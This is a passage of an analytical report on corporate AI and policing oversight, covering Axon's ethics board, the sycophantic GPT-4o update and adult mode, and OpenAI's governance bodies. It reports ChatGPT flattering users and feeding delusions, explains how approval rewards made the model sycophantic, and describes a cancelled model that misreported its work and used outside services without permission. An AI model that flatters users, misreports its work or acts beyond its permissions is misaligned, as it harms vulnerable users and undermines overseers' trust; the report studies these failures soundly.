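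Axon has since expanded its plate-reader business. In February 2026 one of its product managers presented Lightpost, a plate reader that draws power from streetlights, to a group at Stanford University. CodeX's *Axon Fusus & Lightpost* (2026) summarises the talk, in which the manager said that local data-retention laws and agreements with customers govern privacy. The platform has no facial recognition. Axon could accept a recommendation on how to sell plate readers much more easily than a recommendation not to sell them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the 15 recommendations it followed.

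### The Taser drone

Smith had wanted a flying Taser for years. In his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, he imagined an attack on a day-care centre in which a drone installed in the room drops at the sound of gunfire and lets police stun the attacker within two seconds.

In about 2021, Axon brought the board a more modest version, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The members worried that the drone would make police use force more often, especially in communities that were already overpoliced. In spring 2022, after more than a year of discussion, they voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need, and they had begun writing a public report.

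Then a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days later, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Schools and other public places would install the drones in advance, as they do sprinklers. Surveillance cameras with AI would help activate them. The board had never considered this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan before consulting the board, as Axon's own rules required.

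Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. "We have lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner," they wrote. They pointed out that Axon had rejected their advice before and that they had always known they were only advisers. But they would not accept Axon bypassing them on a far more dangerous plan than the one they had just voted against.

Axon paused the project within days of the nine public resignations and the bad press they brought. The vote, by contrast, had not stopped Smith from announcing a larger plan. Some shareholders were angry too. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, later proposed that Axon give up the drones altogether and called the announcement "a tremendous failure of management's self-governance procedures".

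In April 2023, after the pause, Axon wrote on its website that it saw long-term opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can disorient people with a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

Axon's argument for the drone is worth considering, because a stun weapon that replaced a gun could save lives. The company estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of the fatal police shootings it analysed. But it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it, and the figure does not measure how often police would use drones where they would not have fired a gun, which the board feared would happen. By September 2023 Axon had no Taser drone for sale, and it had told investors that it had not shipped one to any customer.

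### A quieter successor

In September 2022 Axon introduced the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, a group of academics and community leaders that advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice-president led it. By then the company had not published the council's operating principles or any of its reports, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

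The council is still Axon's advisory body. In the October announcement of its new Axon Body 5 camera, Axon (2026) calls the council a key part of how the company develops products responsibly. The public has no easy way to find out whether the council has ever opposed a product.

### The Edmonton trial

On 3 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which no police force had done before. Under the plan described in the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would wear the cameras for the rest of the month. Whenever a camera was actively recording, the software would compare faces in view with police mugshots, but the officers would receive no alerts. Specially trained colleagues would check the possible matches later. The police would delete the still images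 after the test and keep the original video under their usual rules.

The police used two watch lists. One held 6,341 people they had flagged, for example as violent, armed or likely to escape, and the other added 724 people wanted for serious crimes, the Associated Press reported. In 2019 the board had considered a similar list, of the "most wanted", but had imagined only a small number of people on it.

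Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that the police had started without her approval. They had sent her office the required privacy assessment on 2 December, the day they announced the trial. The police argued that the rules required them only to submit an assessment, not to wait for an answer. McLeod replied that the law makes no exception for pilot projects, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. She warned that the trial might end before her office had finished its review.

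Axon had declined to say whose software it was using. In April 2026, documents described in CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) identified the supplier as Corsight AI, whose technology Israel has reportedly used for mass surveillance in Gaza. They also showed that a "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week. The police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January, but Biometric Update could not establish whether they got the extension (*Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*). It also reports that police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after a warning of possible demographic bias. Corsight had, however, earned a performance mark from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment.

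Ben Henderson, who chairs the Edmonton Police Commission, said the commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and not objected, because it was only a test. He expected a police report before any further step. Neither the police nor Axon appears to have published results since, so it is still unclear how often the system misidentified people. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, disputes that the trial had any legal basis. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she calls the trial probably "the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she has seen in Canada.

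### Smith against Friedman

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that facial recognition had become much more accurate since 2019 and that rules for its use had become clearer. Police forces elsewhere already had it, and Smith thought a careful company should help set the standard. He called the trial "early-stage field research" and "not a launch". Axon had set the system to avoid false positives even if it missed some people on the list, and a human would check every match.

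"A pilot is a great idea," Friedman told the Associated Press, but he saw none of the transparency or accountability that should come with one. He wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations and show a clear benefit. He also thought elected local representatives should deliberate before the police used such technology, rather than leave the decision to the police alone or to their supplier.

Smith has a good point about research. Laboratory tests cannot fully show how a camera performs on a dark winter street, and a trial without live alerts is much less dangerous than one in which officers act on the matches. But the trial scanned members of the public, and as far as outsiders can tell, Axon began it before meeting several of the board's conditions.

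| What the board wanted in 2019 | What was known about Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far better accuracy in real conditions | Smith reported an improvement, but Axon had not disclosed its evaluations |
| Equal performance across groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Limits on what customers could do | Each police force would choose its own watch list |
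| An open, democratic decision | The police commission had reviewed the plan, but the public heard of it the day before it began |
| Evidence of a benefit | The police planned to assess the benefits after the trial |

A rough calculation shows why the missing error rates matter. The two lists held 7,065 names, about 0.7 per cent of a city of a million. Suppose the cameras scanned 10,000 residents at random, including 70 on a list, and correctly recognised 63 of the 70. If the software wrongly matched 1 per cent of the other 9,930, it would produce about 99 false matches. Three in five matches would then be wrong, even though the software had classified almost 99 per cent of people correctly. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, only about one match in seven would be wrong. Police probably meet people on their lists more often than this assumes, which would lower the share of wrong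 matches in both cases. Human reviewers should catch some of the errors, but Axon told the Associated Press that it was still learning what training and oversight they would need.

### Why Axon waited six years

Smith gave the board some of the credit in 2019. Without it, he said, "we may have moved forward" before understanding what could go wrong, according to *Taser maker won't use facial recognition bodycams*. As chief executive, Smith had an obvious reason to praise a board he had created, but Axon had also filed patents on facial recognition, which shows that it was interested in the technology.

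Still, following the board's advice required little change from Axon at the time. In August 2018, ten months before the board's report, Smith told investors that facial recognition was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon also told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product. Battery life was another obstacle, since a camera could not scan faces continuously for a whole shift.

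Public opposition probably mattered more as the years passed. When Axon made its promise, California and Massachusetts were considering bills to restrict the technology, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. Several states and dozens of cities have since tried to limit police use of it. Axon's main competitor, Motorola Solutions, also says it could put facial recognition into body cameras but has chosen, because of its own ethical principles, not to use it to identify people proactively. Motorola may have been following Axon's example, but both companies faced the same public hostility and risk of new laws.

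The timing also suggests that the board was not the only reason Axon held back. Most of its members left in June 2022, and Axon waited another three and a half years before the Edmonton trial. It deliberately resumed outside the United States, in a place where, Smith wrote, police use was already expanding. The board most likely got Axon to promise publicly to withhold a product it was not ready to sell, with reasons that critics could quote against the company in 2025. Technical limits and fear of a backlash probably did more to make Axon keep that promise.

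Some of those limits are now easing. The Axon Body 5 has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a battery that lasts 20 per cent longer. Axon did not mention facial recognition when it announced the camera, and in July 2026 police in Ottawa were buying Axon cameras without that feature, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition*.

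## ChatGPT: two launches that OpenAI's own experts questioned

Unlike Axon, which sells to police forces, OpenAI deals directly with the people its product might harm. By late 2025 about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, a few of them for many hours a day. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that some of its staff had doubts about, and began withdrawing it three days later. In January 2026 a council of outside advisers unanimously opposed an "adult mode" that would have allowed erotic conversations. OpenAI continued with the plan for two more months before shelving it.

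Neither the staff nor the council had a veto, and both were separate from the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Both worried about people growing too attached to a chatbot designed to please them.

### How OpenAI came to measure usage

OpenAI began as a research laboratory, and for years its staff paid little attention to how often people used its products. That changed under Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 and was running ChatGPT by 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the change in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly usage. Turley recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered.

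By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches this rate because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The rate often does reflect usefulness, but it counts people who cannot stop using ChatGPT the same way as people who return for help with homework.

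OpenAI had known about emotional dependence since 2020, when it supplied the language model behind Replika, an app that offers AI companions. Some Replika users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicide and found it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger said that some later harm to users had been foreseen.

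In autumn 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. They also recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused all of this, since lonely people may also use chatbots more.

The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until OpenAI learned how severe the effects were on some users. A break reminder is easy to build, but it works by reducing usage, which the product team was trying to increase.

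### The review of the April update

In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it.

Meanwhile, Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers trained many candidates in slightly different ways, and OpenAI narrowed them down through a series of checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this launch review in unusual detail. The table shows how the winning candidate, which staff called HH, did at each stage.

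| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do direct harm, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | How a small number of users reacted | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
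| Expert spot checks | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looked at which answers people preferred, how they used the model, and how often they gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For its most advanced models, it also checked for extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and had people attack the model to find its weaknesses.

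Of these checks, only the safety evaluations were designed to block a launch. They were poorly suited to catching sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users against their interest, because they were built around malicious users, and sycophancy harms the users themselves. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made it part of the launch review, and no test in the review measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

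The spot checks, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", did pick up the problem. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check on HH. One member told the Times the team had reported that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going, and it praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves and wrote something vaguer in their test reports. The difference matters because it is much easier to excuse managers for overruling a vague concern than for overruling a warning that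 identified the problem.

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the A/B test results and launched HH. There was a case for launching, since the test had gathered reactions from actual users and a company that held back every update because a few employees disliked its manner would release very little. But OpenAI had already published guidelines that ChatGPT should avoid sycophancy, and a researcher had warned as early as 2021 of models that single-mindedly seek approval. HH was also one of several candidates, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI urgently needed to release it that week.

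### Why rewarding approval produced flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their weights determine how the finished model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. The clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

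As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the average of the two scores, weighted by how much approval counts.

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 | Honest |
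| 25% | 0.725 | 0.675 | Honest |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 | Flattering |

The honest reply scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one on the main signal and 0.4 lower on approval. The two tie when approval has a weight of one third. Above that, the training favours flattery, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

The example also suggests why testing each change separately was not enough. Suppose two changes each add 15 percentage points to the effective weight on approval, which starts at 10%. Either change alone raises the weight to 25%, and honesty still wins, but both together raise it to 40%, which is enough for flattery to win. OpenAI's changes, which also involved ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher training data, had each looked beneficial on its own.

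The A/B test did not help either, because it measured much the same thing as the new signal. If users judge the two replies by approval alone, the flattering one wins by 0.9 to 0.5. A model trained too hard to win approval will therefore do better in such a test, which makes the company more confident. Model Behavior's opinion was valuable because it did not depend on what users had liked.

### Three days later

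OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

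OpenAI could make this correction quickly because it hosted the model, but public ridicule prompted it to act. The reviewers had warned about the problem before launch, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

The repair was also only partial, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was itself sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so hundreds of millions of people went on using GG.

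### What happened to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies.

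Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Its last messages before his death in April included instructions for tying a noose. His parents have sued OpenAI.

HH cannot explain most of this. It was ChatGPT's default model for only a few days, and Raine's conversations about suicide began weeks before its release. The Times cases also lack a comparison group, so they do not show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. They are better evidence that several versions of ChatGPT shared a fault, and that OpenAI could see little of what was happening to its users. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and were not yet searching conversations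 for signs of distress. So even if OpenAI had chosen a full rollback, it would have had to guess which version was safe.

### The promise to block launches

On 2 May OpenAI admitted that releasing HH had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, and to rely on testers' judgement of them even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and add a trial phase for volunteers.

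OpenAI made some changes within months. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a further update that October, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, this update cut the share of responses that fell short in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its safety evaluations and used other language models to grade the answers.

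Outside testers agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare it with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. But it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges. The MIT laboratory also found a large improvement, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

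The numbers were still large after GPT-5's release. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Another 0.15 per cent, or about 1.2 million, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These percentages do not show how many people ChatGPT made ill, since some would have had such symptoms without it.

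OpenAI then came under pressure again, as some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions. Customers could soon choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality.

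A growth target doesn't necessarily make a product harmful. People can become daily users because a chatbot is good at coding, for example. But Turley's message linked the target to the quality that had made ChatGPT safer. If managers judge a product team by daily use, someone else has to be able to insist that a warm reply has become harmful.

A year later, OpenAI kept its promise to block launches in one difficult case. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. It was otherwise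 more capable than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by cancelling it.

In April 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but this time a poor result in such tests helped to stop a launch. This is good evidence that the review had changed, although OpenAI was under other pressures too. The cancellation followed a summer of incidents in which AI systems across the industry had acted without permission. An assistant that misreports its work is also a worse product for paying customers, whereas many users like flattery. OpenAI has also kept testing for harm to vulnerable people. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report for two other models, includes mental health tests with simulated users. But there is no public case of OpenAI withholding a model for being too agreeable when the model was popular in A/B tests.

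### Adult mode and the well-being council

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Belanger (2025) reports in *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* that the council had eight members. A later version of OpenAI's announcement lists six and does not mention the other two. According to Belanger, none of the eight specialised in suicide prevention, although the Raine family's lawsuit was one of the reasons OpenAI was under pressure to make ChatGPT safer.

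Hours after the announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, an article in The Decoder based on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he had not warned his staff and that the timing frustrated some of them. In an earlier interview quoted by The Information, Altman was asked to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. He answered that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, though such things could "juice growth".

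Altman defended the new policy by comparing it to age ratings for films. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and would give adults more freedom while setting new limits for teenagers. This is a respectable position, since erotic fiction is legal and popular, and most adults who read it come to no harm. Banning it for everyone treats hundreds of millions of adults as if they were children or in crisis.

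That argument is weakest for the people the council was worried about. When OpenAI briefed the members in January 2026, all of them opposed the plan. They warned that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Accounts differ over whether the members took a formal vote. A vote would have made little difference, because OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

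OpenAI's staff had identified similar dangers: compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users neglecting real relationships. The company limited the plan to text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson described the result as smut and not pornography. A text-only mode would avoid fake nude photographs, but it does nothing about emotional dependence, which can develop through conversation alone.

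To keep minors out, OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. At one point it misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. Around 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so up to 12 million could have gained access. Many would not have tried, but even one in ten would be 1.2 million. OpenAI replied that its system performed to the industry's standard and that no such system is foolproof. The company could have reduced the error by treating doubtful cases as minors, but this would have meant shutting out more adults or asking them for identification.

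### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI first moved the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, and a spokesperson told Android Authority (2026) that the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users". Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely.

The council probably contributed to this outcome but is unlikely to have decided it. OpenAI heard the objections in January and continued. In a Reuters summary of the Financial Times' report on the shelving, Sriram listed OpenAI's core products and the concerns of employees and investors as the reasons, and did not mention the council.

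Technical problems explain the delays more convincingly. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this was difficult. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that training on sexual material also led the models to write about incest and bestiality, which engineers struggled to filter out. Age estimation was still wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. But OpenAI could have kept working on these problems, so they do not fully explain why it stopped setting a launch date.

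Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They had just seen the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and that same week it listed the lawsuits among its main business risks in a document for investors.

A change of strategy mattered too. Days earlier, OpenAI had closed Sora, its video generator, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. Its managers wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding assistants and other tools for work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Sora's closure suggests that OpenAI might have dropped adult mode even if every adviser had approved of it.

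Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee left over it. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family," he told the Financial Times. Employees and the investors objected at about the same time, so their influence is hard to separate. Staff could slow the work more directly, because they had to build the feature.

Investors could succeed where the council had failed by changing the managers' estimate of what a feature would earn. In the earlier example, the firm that counted only a tenth of the harm came out ahead with a feature that earned 10 units and did 30 units of harm (10 − 3 = 7). If investors persuade the managers that it will earn only 2, the result is 2 − 3 = −1, and the firm holds back without caring any more about its users than before. Erotica was much easier to give up than HH, which in April 2025 was expected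 to raise the rate at which users returned daily, a gain close to the centre of ChatGPT's product goal.

The council may have had more influence through the press than through its direct advice to OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal published the council's objections in March, between the second postponement and the shelving. After that, investors, employees and any future plaintiff knew that OpenAI's own advisers had predicted harm. This influence depended on a leak, because OpenAI had not arranged for the council to publish its advice.

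OpenAI's explanation also partly reflected the council's argument. The company said it lacked "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and emotional attachment and would study their long-term effects before deciding. The council's members may have persuaded some managers, but a company can also conveniently cite the need for more research when a product has become awkward for other reasons.

In early September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Shelving the feature has so far prevented whatever harm it would have done. But OpenAI has not ruled it out, and the council has no power to stop OpenAI from reviving it if the commercial case improves.

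### ChatGPT for Teens

Teenagers were the council's other main subject. In December 2025 OpenAI added rules for users under 18 to its guidelines for model behaviour and promised to put their safety first (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version for users aged 13 to 17. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI enrols every minor it can detect.

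The teen version has tighter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sex. OpenAI also designed it not to use romantic language or suggest that it has feelings for the user. Parents or teenagers can set hours during which ChatGPT guides teenagers towards an answer instead of giving it. Parents with linked accounts can block access at certain times and receive alerts in a few dangerous situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder.

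It is unclear how much the council contributed to this version. ChatGPT for Teens relies on parental controls to limit overuse, and some council members had advised OpenAI on those controls. The ban on romantic language also fits the members' January warning about dependence. But an outsider cannot tell whether they asked for the ban or OpenAI would have adopted it anyway, with the lawsuits pending and the US Federal Trade Commission investigating the effects of chatbots on children.

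Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argued that the launch was an admission. He reasoned that if OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from implying that it has feelings, it is choosing to leave adults with a more harmful product because that product is profitable. He has a point about dependence, since people over 18 can become dependent too. But some of the restrictions would be unreasonable for adults, who may want to write a violent novel or research an eating disorder. It would be better to ask OpenAI why the ban on implied feelings does not apply to everyone, since it would deprive adults of little useful information.

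Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, in the first outside tests of the product, found that some of the promised protections did not work. In October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the organisation had found failures in five key areas and rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Common Sense Media had found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o a year earlier, so it was not simply hostile to OpenAI, and its verdict deserves some weight. However, its testers set out to find faults, so their results do not show how often teenagers meet these problems in ordinary use.

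Even if OpenAI fixes those faults, the teen version protects only the teenagers whom the software identifies as minors. OpenAI has said it is working to make its age estimates more accurate. If the error rate were still 12 per cent, about one minor in eight would use the adult version, without the extra limits.

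## OpenAI and Anthropic: oversight bodies with legal power over the company

The people who questioned ChatGPT's April 2025 update and its adult mode could only try to persuade OpenAI's managers. But a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can overrule the managers and halt any release, and two state attorneys general made the company promise to preserve that power. Anthropic has given a group of outsiders the right to choose most of its directors. Google's panels and Axon's board had no comparable powers.

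### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, but capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board. Formally, the directors could cancel a product, replace the chief executive or close the business.

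On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no examples. Within three days Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because investors might have abandoned a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, kept his seat.

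The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in money and computers that came from Microsoft. If the directors had insisted on their decision, they could have ended up controlling a company with little value left.

The crisis did not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous product. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, according to a summary OpenAI published in 2024. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board learned of the launch too late to veto it. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so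 little. Employees might have accepted a delayed product, or even a dismissal backed by published evidence, much more readily than the sudden loss of a popular chief executive.

Elon Musk later tried to enforce the nonprofit's mission in court, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned it to enrich insiders. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that witnesses, including a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, suggested that OpenAI was neglecting its mission. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

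The board's use of its power also helped end the old structure. Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI at first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became a separate oversight body under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder names the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers were to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases.

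In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and held shares worth about $130 billion, according to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit on the public's behalf, and both had been reviewing the plan. They agreed not to object in return for commitments, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

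- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and see what its directors see.
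- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board.

On safety, this is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may trade off the public purpose against profit. Unlike DeepMind's ban on military use, it also has an outside enforcer, because California can take a dispute to court. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and OpenAI must notify the state before making material changes to the committee's authority.

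The membership of the two boards weakens this oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a compliance review by campaigners who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, reports that the Foundation had ten directors in September 2026 and that all except Kolter were also directors of the company. The campaigners counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major customer. Under the agreement, these directors are to disregard investors' interests on safety questions but consider them on others. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which questions count as safety questions.

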